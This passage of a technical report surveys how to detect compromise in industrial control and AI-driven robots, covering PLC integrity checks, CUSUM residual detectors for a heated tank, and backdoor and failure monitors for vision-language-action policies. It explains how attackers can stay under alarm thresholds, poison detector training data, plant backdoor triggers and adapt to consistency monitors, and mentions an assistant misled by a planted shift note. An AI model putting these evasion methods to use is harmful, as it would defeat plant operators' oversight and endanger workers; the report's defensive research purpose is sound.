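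SRLR records the PLC's inputs and outputs during normal operation and searches for a formula that connects them. A neural network proposes formulas and receives a higher reward for shorter, more accurate ones. Many controllers respond to an error's accumulated total or its rate of change. For these, SRLR can use the Laplace transform, which turns integrals and derivatives into division and multiplication by a variable s. If a controller switches between modes, SRLR finds a formula for each. Once deployed, SRLR raises an alarm when the PLC's commands differ too much from the formula's predictions.

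For the tank, the formula would give the heater power expected at each temperature and setpoint. Comparing this with the actual power would reveal a PLC that someone had reprogrammed to heat harder. It would not reveal that an intruder had changed the setpoint to 71 °C, because the PLC would still apply its normal logic to the new setpoint.

Zhou, Sourav and colleagues first simulated the controller that keeps a power grid's frequency steady. SRLR flagged 99.6% of the samples in which an attacker had falsified the controller's output, 99.3% of those in which the attacker had altered its settings and 96.9% of those in which the attacker had repeatedly disabled it. In each case, more than 99.7% of the flagged samples came from attacks.

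The results were weaker on recordings from SWaT, a small but real water-treatment plant in Singapore. SRLR produced 15 rules and flagged 72% of the attacked samples. The figure rises to 92% if one alarm during an attack counts as detecting all of it. Eleven of the 36 attacks altered sensor values that the recovered logic could not check, so the researchers added simple checks for values outside the normal range. They also tried every alarm threshold and reported the best result, whereas a plant has to choose its threshold in advance.

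The reported false-alarm rate was 0.68% of normal samples. At one sample a second, that is almost 590 false alarms a day, though many would merge into longer alarms. Some of the reported false alarms came from a tank still recovering from an attack.

Training on the SWaT data took about four hours. In a separate test with a software PLC, collecting a sample took 1.4 milliseconds and checking it took another 1.9 milliseconds. The rules and their code needed about 2 MB of storage. The plant would have to repeat the training after each approved change to the program. SRLR is unsuitable for controllers whose logic has no short formula, such as those that solve an optimization problem at every step.

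### What integrity checks catch and miss

All these methods compare a system with an approved or recorded version of itself, so they cannot show that that version was safe. A VLA that already had a backdoor when the supplier signed it would pass every check, and so would an unaltered assistant that acts on a false shift note.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a file | Changes made after signing | Old signed versions; files signed with a stolen key |
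| Secure boot | Altered start-up software | Changes after start-up |
| Hash of the weights | A replaced or altered model file | Changes in memory after the check |
| Attestation | Unapproved software at start-up; replayed reports | Anything the hardware did not measure; later changes |
| Memory checks during operation | Altered weights in the parts checked | Unprotected weights; damage done between checks |
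| MARS | Writes by PLC applications without permission | Misuse of a real permission; values restored within a cycle |
| SRLR | PLC commands that break the recovered logic | Wrong setpoints; false readings that fit the logic |
| All of the above | | A model poisoned before signing; a sound model given false inputs |

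## Detecting compromise from process measurements

An approved model that acts on a false reading of a tank's temperature passes every integrity check, but the tank's behaviour may still reveal the attack. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues argued in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011) that intruders may hide how they reprogrammed a computer, but not their final goal, because harming a physical process produces data that don't match its expected behaviour. Their main example was Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that reprogrammed PLCs and could alter the data they returned without the operators noticing.

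This kind of detection works better for the tank than for the robot arm. The arm's movements change with every bottle, so it needs monitors that examine the policy itself.

### Residuals

The detector predicts each measurement and compares the prediction with the value the sensor reports. The difference is the residual, r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t), where y is the reported value and ŷ the prediction. The prediction can come from physical equations or from a model fitted to past data. For the tank, a heat balance would do:

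T(t+1) = T(t) + [P(t) − k(T(t) − R)] / C

Here T is the liquid's temperature, R the room's temperature and P the heater's power. The constant k is the heat lost each second for every degree the liquid is above room temperature, C is the heat needed to warm the liquid by one degree, and t is the time in seconds.

Suppose k is 100 watts per degree and the room is at 20 °C. Holding the tank at 60 °C then takes 4,000 watts. If the sensor reads 60 °C but is 5 °C too low, the liquid is at 65 °C, and holding it there takes 4,500 watts. For that power the equation gives 65 °C, which is 5 °C above the reading, so the residual is −5 °C.

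Like SRLR, the heat balance would miss a wrong setpoint from a manipulated assistant, because the liquid does reach the set temperature and the residual stays near zero. Detecting this attack requires comparing the setpoint with the temperature the current product needs.

### Adding up small deviations

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be above the largest ordinary errors, so the test misses a smaller deviation even if it lasts for hours. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

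S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero. The allowance b must be larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation, or S would climb even without an attack.

For the tank, let b be 0.5 °C and the threshold 5. A sustained residual of 1.0 °C adds 0.5 to the total at each sample. The total reaches 5 at the tenth sample and exceeds the threshold at the eleventh, at 5.5, which raises the alarm. A residual held at 0.5 °C adds nothing to the total, so it never raises the alarm.

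In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on a room-sized water-treatment plant. Its PLC starts an acid pump when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. They tuned both tests to a false-alarm probability of 1%. Both tests detected a falsified pH reading. In a second attack, the pump kept running after commands to stop, but its status was reported as stopped. Only the test that accumulated residuals detected this attack. Most of the earlier work they reviewed used the simpler test, which does not accumulate residuals.

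### What an attacker can do without raising an alarm

An attacker who knows the detector can stay below its threshold. If S starts at zero and no alarm occurs in n samples, the rule implies:

|r(1)| + |r(2)| + … + |r(n)| ≤ nb + h

where h is the threshold. The attacker can therefore use the amount h once, but only b at every sample. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes the worst case, in which the attacker immediately drives the total up to the threshold and holds it there. For the tank, that means one residual of 5.5 °C followed by 0.5 °C indefinitely. Over a day of one-second samples, the average residual can't exceed 0.5 °C by any meaningful amount.

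The damage this allows depends on how the model uses past temperatures. If the model starts from a trusted temperature and then uses only heater power and room temperature, the residual contains the sensor's whole error. The attacker can then hide a lasting error of about 0.5 °C, which would not spoil the product. If the model instead restarts from each new reading, the residual contains only the latest change in the error. An attacker could then shift the reading by another 0.5 °C every second and hide an error of 5 °C within ten seconds. Even if sensor noise were low enough to set b at 0.01 °C, reaching 5 °C would take just over eight minutes.

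If a model never corrects itself, small errors in its constants can build up into false alarms. Many detectors therefore use a Kalman filter, which moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading. This correction also makes the estimate partly follow readings that an attacker falsifies slowly, so the drift is harder to detect. An independent measurement helps with this problem. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used the connection between two stages of a water-treatment process to detect attacks downstream of where they occurred. The bottler could similarly use a second thermometer in the pipe that carries liquid out of the tank, provided the same intruder can't falsify both thermometers.

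CUSUM works best against persistent changes, so an attacker can also evade it by attacking in bursts, as *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out. In the example, five samples with residuals of 1.5 °C bring the total to 5 without an alarm. If normal residuals then average 0.2 °C, the total returns to zero after about 17 samples and the attacker can repeat the burst.

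An attack that triggers no alarms might be noticed because the usual false alarms stop. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes these zero-alarm attacks from hidden attacks, which raise alarms at the normal false-alarm rate. Hidden attacks are especially effective against the single-sample test, because an alarm shows only that the residual crossed the threshold, not by how much. The alarm log should therefore also record the size of the residual.

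The signs of the residuals can also reveal an attack. In normal operation, residuals should be positive and negative about equally often, but an attacker who pushes the reading one way produces a long run of the same sign. If samples are independent and arrive once a second, a run of 20 or more occurs by chance about once every 12 days. An attacker could avoid long runs by alternating large residuals in one direction with tiny ones in the other, so the test should compare sizes as well as signs.

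Urbina and colleagues measure a detector by the damage an attacker can still do without raising an alarm, because a well-informed attacker can always evade detection to some extent. They plot the largest undetected deviation against the average time between false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, accumulating residuals limited the damage better than testing them one at a time. Attackers also found it harder to manipulate an actuator undetected than to falsify a sensor reading. The controller can also help if it adjusts heater power according to the accumulated temperature error, because it will then gradually cancel a small constant amount of power that an intruder adds.

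### Setting an alarm budget

The threshold should depend on how many false alarms the staff can investigate. With one test a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 86 false alarms a day. Limiting them to one a day would require a rate of about 0.0012%.

Testing less often also reduces the number of false alarms. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) uses one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per sample then gives about three false alarms a day, and 1% gives about 29. Detection is slower, because the eleven samples in the tank example would take five and a half minutes instead of eleven seconds. This delay is acceptable for the tank, since the gateway's limit on setpoint changes leaves more than an hour before a wrong setpoint spoils the product.

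*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes how to calculate a CUSUM threshold from the desired false-alarm rate, the process dynamics and the noise. A plant should still check the threshold on its own records. If it aims for one false alarm a day, ten days of normal operation should produce about ten, give or take three. A few hours of records are far too short to check so low a rate.

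Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker cause larger or longer deviations before the alarm. Doubling it from 5 to 10 would delay the alarm for a 1.0 °C residual from the eleventh sample to the twenty-first. It would also allow a single residual of 10.5 °C without an alarm. The lasting error the attacker can hide depends on b, so it would remain 0.5 °C.

### Testbeds and flattering scores

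Researchers usually test detectors on recordings from a few small plants built for research. The best known is SWaT, the Singapore water-treatment plant used in the SRLR tests. Its dataset contains seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, according to *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also often use WADI, a water-distribution testbed, and HAI, which simulates part of its own process.

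Papers often summarize a detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that belong to an attack) and recall (the share of samples belonging to an attack that the detector flags). If P is precision and R is recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so a detector scores well only if both are high.

Many papers apply point adjustment before calculating the score, which counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. This makes long attacks easy to detect by chance. A detector that ignores the measurements and flags 1% of samples at random has a 95% chance of flagging at least one sample in an attack that lasts 300 samples. If 12% of the data come from such attacks, about the share in SWaT, point adjustment raises this detector's F1 from 0.02 to 0.94.

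Point adjustment counts an alarm in the final second of an attack the same as one in the first. An operator may reasonably care more about noticing an attack than about flagging every second of it, but the delay still matters, so it is more useful to report the share of attacks detected, the delay for each and the number of false alarms a day. Bommireddy and colleagues don't use point adjustment, and they warn that their F1 of 0.91 on SWaT isn't directly comparable with published scores that use it.

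### From a simulator to a real plant

Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, and on a real test facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance, scaled to each sensor's normal range, to recordings from both. The results below are for an attacker who knows the physics and keeps every value within plausible limits.

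The classical detectors use established statistical methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which learns how the sensors normally vary together and flags departures from that pattern. The neural detectors are an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce normal data, and a network that forecasts the next values. The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged, at a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

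| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes like an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related sensors moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Growing noise and loss of precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
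| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with missing readings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The neural family's detection rates fell on five of the seven disturbances, in one case from 1.00 to 0.10, while the best classical rate fell on only one. A simulator therefore gives a poor estimate of how often a neural detector will raise an alarm in a real plant. The ranking of the detectors was somewhat more consistent, though about 22% of pairs reversed order at this false-alarm rate, and the correlation was not clearly significant in every analysis. A plant may be able to use a simulator to choose candidate detectors, but it needs its own recordings to estimate their detection rates.

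The classical columns also look better than any single detector would, because Blakely took the best of four classical detectors for each disturbance but only the best of two neural ones. One classical detector, which responds to how quickly readings change, did no better than chance when the disturbance shifted a plant sensor by a constant amount. It also ranked a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, but PCA identified the frozen sensor almost perfectly. A plant that installs two detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

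These rates are shares of samples, not of attacks. A rate of 0.06 means about seven flagged samples per hour of attack, compared with roughly one every eight hours in normal operation. An operator might well notice the difference if the flags were spread evenly across attacks.

The row on small setpoint changes is the most relevant to the packing plant, because a manipulated assistant would make this kind of change. The perfect classical result needs caution because Blakely wrote the new setpoints into old recordings, so the rest of the plant did not respond as it would in a real attack. It is unclear whether this made detection easier or harder. The detectors had also trained on the period used to test them, and none of the disturbances adapted to the detector.

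Every detector family failed against replay because old readings from a steady process look like new ones. Bommireddy and colleagues suggest checking the timing between sensors, since replaying one sensor's readings can disturb their usual timing relative to the others even when the values look normal. The tank's owner could also vary the heater's power slightly at unpredictable times and check that the temperature responds, since an earlier recording would not contain the right response.

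The sodium facility was in a steady state in 96.4% of the labelled segments of its record, with no start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely expects neural methods to do better in plants that change state often. The tank switches between products, so the bottler can't assume that the classical methods would perform best there too.

### When normal operation changes

A detector can distinguish attacks from normal operation and still be unusable. In *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues examined the residuals of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. They combined each detector's residuals into one score that accounts for their normal size and correlations. They set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on the normal training data, so about 1% of later normal samples should have exceeded it.

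On SWaT, four of the five detectors flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of normal samples. For three of these four, the scores of normal samples had risen since training, but attacked samples still tended to score higher. The AUC of these three, the probability that a random attacked sample scores higher than a random normal one, was between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. The fourth detector was TranAD, whose AUC was below 0.5. The fifth, GeCo, derives a model of the process from normal operation and flagged only 1.3% of normal samples.

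The same problem could occur in the tank on a smaller scale. If worn insulation increases heat loss by 2.5%, the PLC needs 4,100 watts to hold 60 °C. A free-running heat balance that still used the old constant would eventually predict 61 °C. The residual of 1.0 °C would then trigger the cumulative-sum alarm every eleven samples, even though the liquid is at the right temperature.

Moving the threshold sometimes fixes this. Shi and colleagues recalculated it every hour from the previous 12 hours of data. This cut the false-alarm rate of one detector, NSIBF, to 3.3%, and NSIBF flagged 71.1% of attacked samples. At one test a second, that rate would still mean about 2,850 false alarms a day. The false-alarm rate of another detector, GDN, remained at 10.4% until they also updated its record of normal residuals. The rate then fell to 1.3%, and GDN flagged 35.1% of attacked samples.

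An attacker can exploit updating, because the detector may learn the attack as normal. One SWaT attack lasts about ten hours, long enough to fill most of a 12-hour window. GeCo's AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.518 after updating, though its original record had needed no update. Across the 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average AUC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with updates in all of them. Updating only where scores had stayed high for a long time raised it to 0.809. This check required the whole recording, so a plant could not use it in the same form during operation.

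An attacker who shifts the tank's sensor readings slowly enough could get the shifted data into the detector's training set, and the updated detector would then classify it as normal. A person should therefore approve each update after comparing the new data with an independent thermometer, and the plant should keep the old model running for a while.

### Contaminated training data

An attacker may not need to wait for an update if the original training data already contain attacks. This can also happen by accident, for example when someone exports a week of records without realizing an intruder was active. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues added SWaT attack samples to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors. The table gives F1 scores without point adjustment for four detectors that lost about half their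 score or more when the added samples equalled 1% of the clean data.

| Detector | What it compares | Clean data | 1% random attack samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A sequence with its reconstruction | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | Local density around a sample | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| ABOD | Angles to neighbouring samples | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest sample | 0.85 | 0.34 |

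KNN treats a new sample as normal if it lies close to at least five training samples. Once the training data contains a few similar attack samples, the next attack of that kind has close neighbours, so KNN treats it as normal. PCA summarizes the whole training set, so a few attack samples affect it less.

PCA and a support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, each scored about 0.81 with clean training data. Their scores fell by at most 0.05 and 0.07, respectively, under any contamination tested, even when the added samples equalled 10% of the clean data. Both missed about 30% of attacked samples even with clean training data. Two other methods were equally stable but scored lower on clean data.

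The tests used random and deliberately similar attack samples, but none optimized against a particular detector. Ozbek and colleagues also set each threshold using clean, labelled data that included known attacks. Few plants have such data, and an intruder who contaminated the training records might have contaminated these too. A plant can reduce this risk by training on records that staff have checked against laboratory samples or other independent measurements, and by storing a signed copy of them.

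### How quickly an alarm comes

Detection delay is hard to infer from scores over a whole dataset. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay for one SWaT attack, number 41, which slowly manipulates a water level. The paper's detector raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, while the neural detectors TranAD and USAD took 88.0 and 112.5 seconds.

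Their detector fits a set of linear equations to normal data and uses a Kalman filter to produce residuals. It then compares the mean and correlations of the last 60 residuals with their normal values. This can reveal an attack that leaves each sensor's average unchanged but changes how the sensors vary together. On an ordinary processor, each calculation took 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 75.3 milliseconds for TranAD, so the detector could run on modest hardware beside the tank.

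The difference in delay was measured on a single attack, and the narrow confidence intervals do not account for variation between attacks. Across all of SWaT, the new detector's F1 score was 0.832, almost the same as TranAD's 0.825. Kreso and colleagues also set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, which would mean 864 false alarms a day at one test a second. A plant that allowed only a few a day would need a higher threshold and might take much longer than 43.5 seconds to detect the attack.

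### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they ask of the plant's staff as well as in how much they detect.

| | Physical model | Statistical model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Equipment data and enough records to estimate a few constants | Days or weeks of verified normal records | Verified normal records from every operating state, plus more computing |
| Upkeep | Measure the constants again after equipment changes | Refit and reset thresholds when normal operation changes | Retrain, reset thresholds and repeat the tests |
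| Explanation for operators | "The heater's power implies 65 °C, but the sensor reads 60 °C" | The sensors that departed from their usual pattern | Often the sensors with the largest errors, without a physical reason |

The categories overlap, since Kreso and colleagues fitted physical-style equations to data. They used seven days of normal operation for SWaT and 14 for WADI. Training times also vary widely. In tests by Ozbek and colleagues, PCA took 1.5 seconds and the LSTM autoencoder took 140 seconds with a graphics processor. *PhaseNet++* took about seven hours. Even seven hours is practical if training is rare, and the larger burden is likely to be the staff time needed to verify the data and test the new version after each change.

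Operators need an explanation to decide what to do about an alarm. If they can see that heater power and temperature disagree, they know to check the sensor with a separate thermometer. With only a high score from a neural network, they may have to search through dozens of readings.

For a single heated tank, a heat balance with a cumulative-sum test is the sensible starting point because the equation has only a few constants and an engineer can check each one. A statistical model is more practical for a large chemical plant, which may have hundreds of interacting measurements and no complete set of equations. The evidence so far gives little reason to start with a neural network in a steady process. If the process changes state often, a neural network could be worth testing on the plant's own records, at a false-alarm rate its staff can handle.

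## Detecting compromise from the model's behaviour

Monitors for the robot arm examine the parts of the image the policy relies on, its internal calculations and the movements it chooses.

Some of these monitors are failure monitors, which detect that a task is going wrong, whatever the cause. Others are attack detectors, which check for signs of a trigger or a manipulated input, even if the robot is moving smoothly. If a wet bottle slips from the gripper, only the failure monitor should respond. If a backdoor makes the arm pack a bottle neatly into the wrong carton, the failure monitor may miss it, and the plant then depends on the attack detector. A patch that freezes the arm should set off both.

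### What a monitor reads

The robot's actions are the easiest signal to obtain. Some VLAs predict 50 movements, carry out ten and then predict again, so most of each prediction overlaps with the next. If consecutive predictions differ sharply where they overlap, the policy may be behaving erratically. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops failure monitors that check for such inconsistencies and for deviations in task progress.

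Other monitors read the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) or its attention weights (which determine how much each part of the input contributes). Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse. A written plan is available only if a language model produces one.

To set a monitor's alarm threshold, an engineer records normal runs and notes the highest score in each. In conformal calibration, a common method, the engineer sorts the scores of n runs from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

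k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the target false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a target of 5%, k is 95, so four of the 99 runs score above the threshold. The method keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 5%, provided that future normal runs resemble the recorded ones and the engineer fixed the scoring method beforehand. If the bottler switches to glossy labels, that guarantee no longer holds.

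Calibration runs for a failure monitor must be successful, which staff can check by looking in the carton. Runs for a backdoor detector may include failures but must not contain a trigger, which is harder to check because staff don't know what the trigger looks like.

### Failure monitors

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a VLA's attention moves between objects. Its software outlines the objects in the camera image and measures the attention on each, giving more weight to attention that influences the next movement. It then divides the attention into four shares: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper. In the packing cell, the bottle and carton should receive most of the attention at the right moments, and a rising share for a roll of tape would be suspicious.

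The monitor compares these shares with a recording of a successful run. Because two good runs may differ in speed, it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of either sequence to find the best match. The cost of matching the first i samples of the run to the first j samples of the recording is

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

where c(i, j) is the difference between the shares at those two samples. From these costs the monitor calculates two scores. One rises when attention departs from the recorded sequence, and the other stays high if the sequence never finishes. An arm that stalls before reaching the bottle might keep the first score low, but the second would reveal the problem. The monitor ignores the first two seconds and stops the robot when either score has exceeded its threshold for three seconds, so no stop can come before five seconds.

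Darwish and colleagues tested four VLAs in the LIBERO simulator. Each received 130 reworded versions of familiar instructions and had 20 seconds per run.

| Policy | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median time of stop in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
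| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

The 100% for π0.5 rests on only 11 failures. A monitor with a true detection rate of 76% would stop all 11 about 5% of the time. In most of the failures the monitor did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but physically missed it. The researchers calculated the stops afterwards from recorded runs, so the monitor has not yet halted a moving robot.

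The simulator supplied exact outlines of the objects, which a factory camera cannot do. When image-segmentation software supplied the outlines instead, including the gripper's, the detection rate ranged from 76% to 100%. If a supplier refuses access to the model's attention, a plant could apply the same stopping rule to the robot's actions. In the tests, this detected 72% of failures for OpenVLA, 80% for OpenVLA-OFT and all of them for the other two policies.

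None of these runs involved an attacker. *OGAM* might detect a patch like the one Wang, Han and colleagues designed, which draws attention away from the objects in the instruction, but nobody has tested it against such a patch. The experiments do show how easily an ordinary failure could look like an attack, since a robot that ignores its instruction and handles the wrong object may only have received an unfamiliar request. Darwish and colleagues combined familiar actions and objects into 87 new instructions, 24 of which the robot should have been able to carry out. None of the four policies completed any of the 24. In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA performed or attempted a task from its training instead, and 13 runs created unrequested hazards, such as a tipped wine bottle.

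Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use activations to estimate how much of a task remains. They label each moment t of a successful run of length T with the value 1 − t/T, then fit a linear formula that predicts this value from the activations. During operation, the score is

s(t) = p(t) − (1 − t/μ)

where p(t) is the predicted share of the task remaining and μ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose packing a bottle normally takes 20 seconds. After ten seconds, half the task should remain. If the formula estimates 80%, the score is 0.3, which means that the robot is behind schedule. The monitor ignores robots that are ahead of schedule.

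The calculation takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 for Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that judges a robot's progress from video. The alarms come much later, because the monitor can't detect a failure until the robot has fallen behind. In 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures, the monitor had detected 19% of failures by the middle of the run and 64% by the end, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, its alarms came 60% of the way through a failed run, or 12 seconds into a 20-second packing task.

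Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded 120 runs of six tasks on a real robot arm. They report an average AUC of 0.78 for distinguishing moments after a failure from normal ones, but their figures for the six tasks average 0.72, including 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The 0.26 may be a misprint, because the same task scored 0.84 when the formula had been fitted only to other tasks. They give no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate for the real arm.

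A skilled attacker could evade a monitor based on progress. For example, if a backdoor makes the arm pack the wrong bottle at the usual speed, the estimated progress may look normal.

### Backdoor detectors

A backdoor detector looks for unusual activity inside the model when a trigger is present. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's uncertainty at each point of the image and in each layer as u = V/(S + V), where V is the number of possible output symbols and S is the total support the activations give them. In an ordinary scene, the uncertainty varies between objects and background. In the backdoored models studied, a trigger made it almost uniform in the late layers and unusually scattered in an early one.

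The detector combines these signs into a score and sets its threshold from runs without a trigger. When the score exceeds the threshold, the software covers small parts of the image one at a time. If covering one part returns the score to normal, the software treats that part as the trigger and paints over it before the model chooses its next movement.

Fu and colleagues tested the detector on two backdoors with visible triggers in LIBERO. One survives later training on clean data, so a plant could not rely on retraining to remove it. The detector flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for one backdoor and all 2,000 for the other, with no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs for each. If those runs were independent, the actual false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 0.15% for either model. The detector needed 6 to 21 milliseconds per query in normal runs, at most about a fifth of the time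 the packing cell's VLA has for each movement. Searching for the trigger raised the average to between 16 and 50 milliseconds in triggered runs.

In a separate test on stored measurements, increasing the calibration data from five normal samples to 40 reduced false alarms from 17.2% to 2.5%. On a real robot arm, a purple block used as the trigger cut success to one run in 30 on each of two tasks. Painting over the block restored success to 15 and 24 runs, close to the 17 and 28 that the backdoored model achieved without the trigger. Fu and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for the robot arm test.

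*TMT* (2026) trains two small networks on trigger-free runs of the suspect model. The input network learns what data entering the model's main layers normally look like, given the previous query. The layer network learns how activations normally change from one layer to the next. An unusually large error in either network raises an alarm.

The paper compares this detector with ten others, including its own adaptation of *TrustVLA*, on three backdoors in OpenVLA-OFT. BadVLA makes the robot fail its task, GoBA makes it pursue a different goal, and DropVLA makes it open the gripper at the wrong time. The table gives the share of triggered runs detected, then the share of normal runs falsely flagged. "Familiar" means the detector's training runs included the task.

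| Backdoor | *TMT*, familiar tasks | *TMT*, new tasks | *TrustVLA*, familiar tasks | *TrustVLA*, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.2% | 100% / 0.6% |
| GoBA | 95.4% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 18.6% / 22.2% | 18.0% / 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 100% / 1.3% | 73.6% / 0% | 10.0% / 21.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

On BadVLA, the comparison confirms the strong results of Fu and colleagues. On GoBA, *TrustVLA* flagged a larger share of normal runs than of triggered ones. Fu and colleagues claim to detect only visible triggers that occupy a small part of the image. DropVLA is partly outside that claim because its trigger combines a word with a red dot, but GoBA's trigger is a physical object. The comparison should be repeated independently, because the developers of a rival method ran it and describe it as post hoc. Even so, near-perfect detection of two backdoors is weak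 evidence that a method will detect a third one.

A plant may need both kinds of monitor. In the same comparison, ReDiffuser, which flags unfamiliar conditions, detected every BadVLA run on new tasks but only 15.1% of GoBA runs, in which the robot competently did something else.

The packing cell repeats one task, so the figures for familiar tasks are more relevant to it. *TMT* chooses which pair of layers to watch after the input network has flagged a suspicious run and further scores have confirmed it, so a plant facing its first attack has only the input network to rely on. On familiar tasks, the input network alone detected 100% of BadVLA runs, 95.4% of GoBA runs and 100% of DropVLA runs. On new tasks, it still detected 100% of BadVLA runs but only 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs. A bottler that adds a new packing task should therefore retrain the detector before production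 starts.

On familiar tasks, the detector raised an alarm immediately for BadVLA, but on average it took 2.4 queries after the trigger appeared for DropVLA and 3.1 for GoBA. Darwish and colleagues queried the same model every 0.8 seconds. At that rate, 3.1 queries take about 2.5 seconds, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels more than a metre in that time. The detector might save the rest of a batch, but the light curtain is still needed to protect people.

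*TMT* also detected every GoBA run on a real arm, with no false alarms, in a test with 30 runs for each of two new tasks. The test was probably too easy to distinguish good detectors from bad ones, because RND, a general anomaly detector that read only the robot's own state, did equally well despite having detected just 0.6% of GoBA runs on new tasks in simulation.

### Checking written plans

When a language model plans a robot's work, software can inspect the plan before the robot moves. PROTEA, for example, checks each step in turn. In the *MuTRAP* demonstration, a trigger replaced slicing an apple with cutting a hand. Because the harmful step appeared in the plan, a checker could have rejected it without knowing the trigger.

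Some steps are harmful only in a particular order. Suppose the bottler gave its assistant wider permissions and the assistant planned to drain the tank and then raise the setpoint. Each step is routine, but together they heat an empty tank. So the checker has to update its record of the tank's state after each step and test the next step against that record.

Ordinary code can do this check for a tank. A more open-ended task, such as tidying a workbench, may require a second language model as the checker, and a planted note could mislead that model too. The checker should therefore receive the operator's request, the proposed steps and readings taken directly from the equipment, but not the shift notes. Its false-alarm rate on routine plans also needs measuring, because operators will bypass a checker that often rejects them.

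An approved plan does not guarantee safe movements, because a VLA that carries out the steps may have its own backdoor. In the packing cell, checking plans would protect the assistant's setpoint changes but not the arm, whose VLA writes no plan.

### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Most of the detection rates above come from attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor, but a real attacker may have studied it. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested a consistency check in simulation. The check separated crude text attacks from normal behaviour almost perfectly (AUC 0.996), but performed at chance level (AUC 0.493) against an attacker who had adapted to it.

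A detection rate measured only on known attacks is closer to a best case than a forecast. The false-alarm rate is more dependable because it comes from normal runs, which the attacker does not design. An attacker could still trigger false alarms to stop production or to teach staff to ignore the monitor.

Fu and colleagues ran a small test against an adaptive attacker by training backdoored models to make the detector's measurements look normal even when the trigger was present. They used two strengths of disguise, and at each strength the detector flagged all 50 triggered runs and none of the normal ones. They argue that such an attacker faces conflicting demands, because the model must look normal internally, work normally without the trigger and still fail when the trigger appears. This is plausible, but they tested only two strengths of one disguise on one group of tasks. Their claims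 don't cover attackers who both imitate normal activity and hide the trigger's location.

A monitor need not stop every attacker if it is one of several layers that fail for different reasons. An attacker who evades the backdoor detector still faces the gateway's limits, the light curtain and perhaps an inspection of the finished cartons. The light curtain does not depend on the VLA's activations, so disguising them does not affect it.

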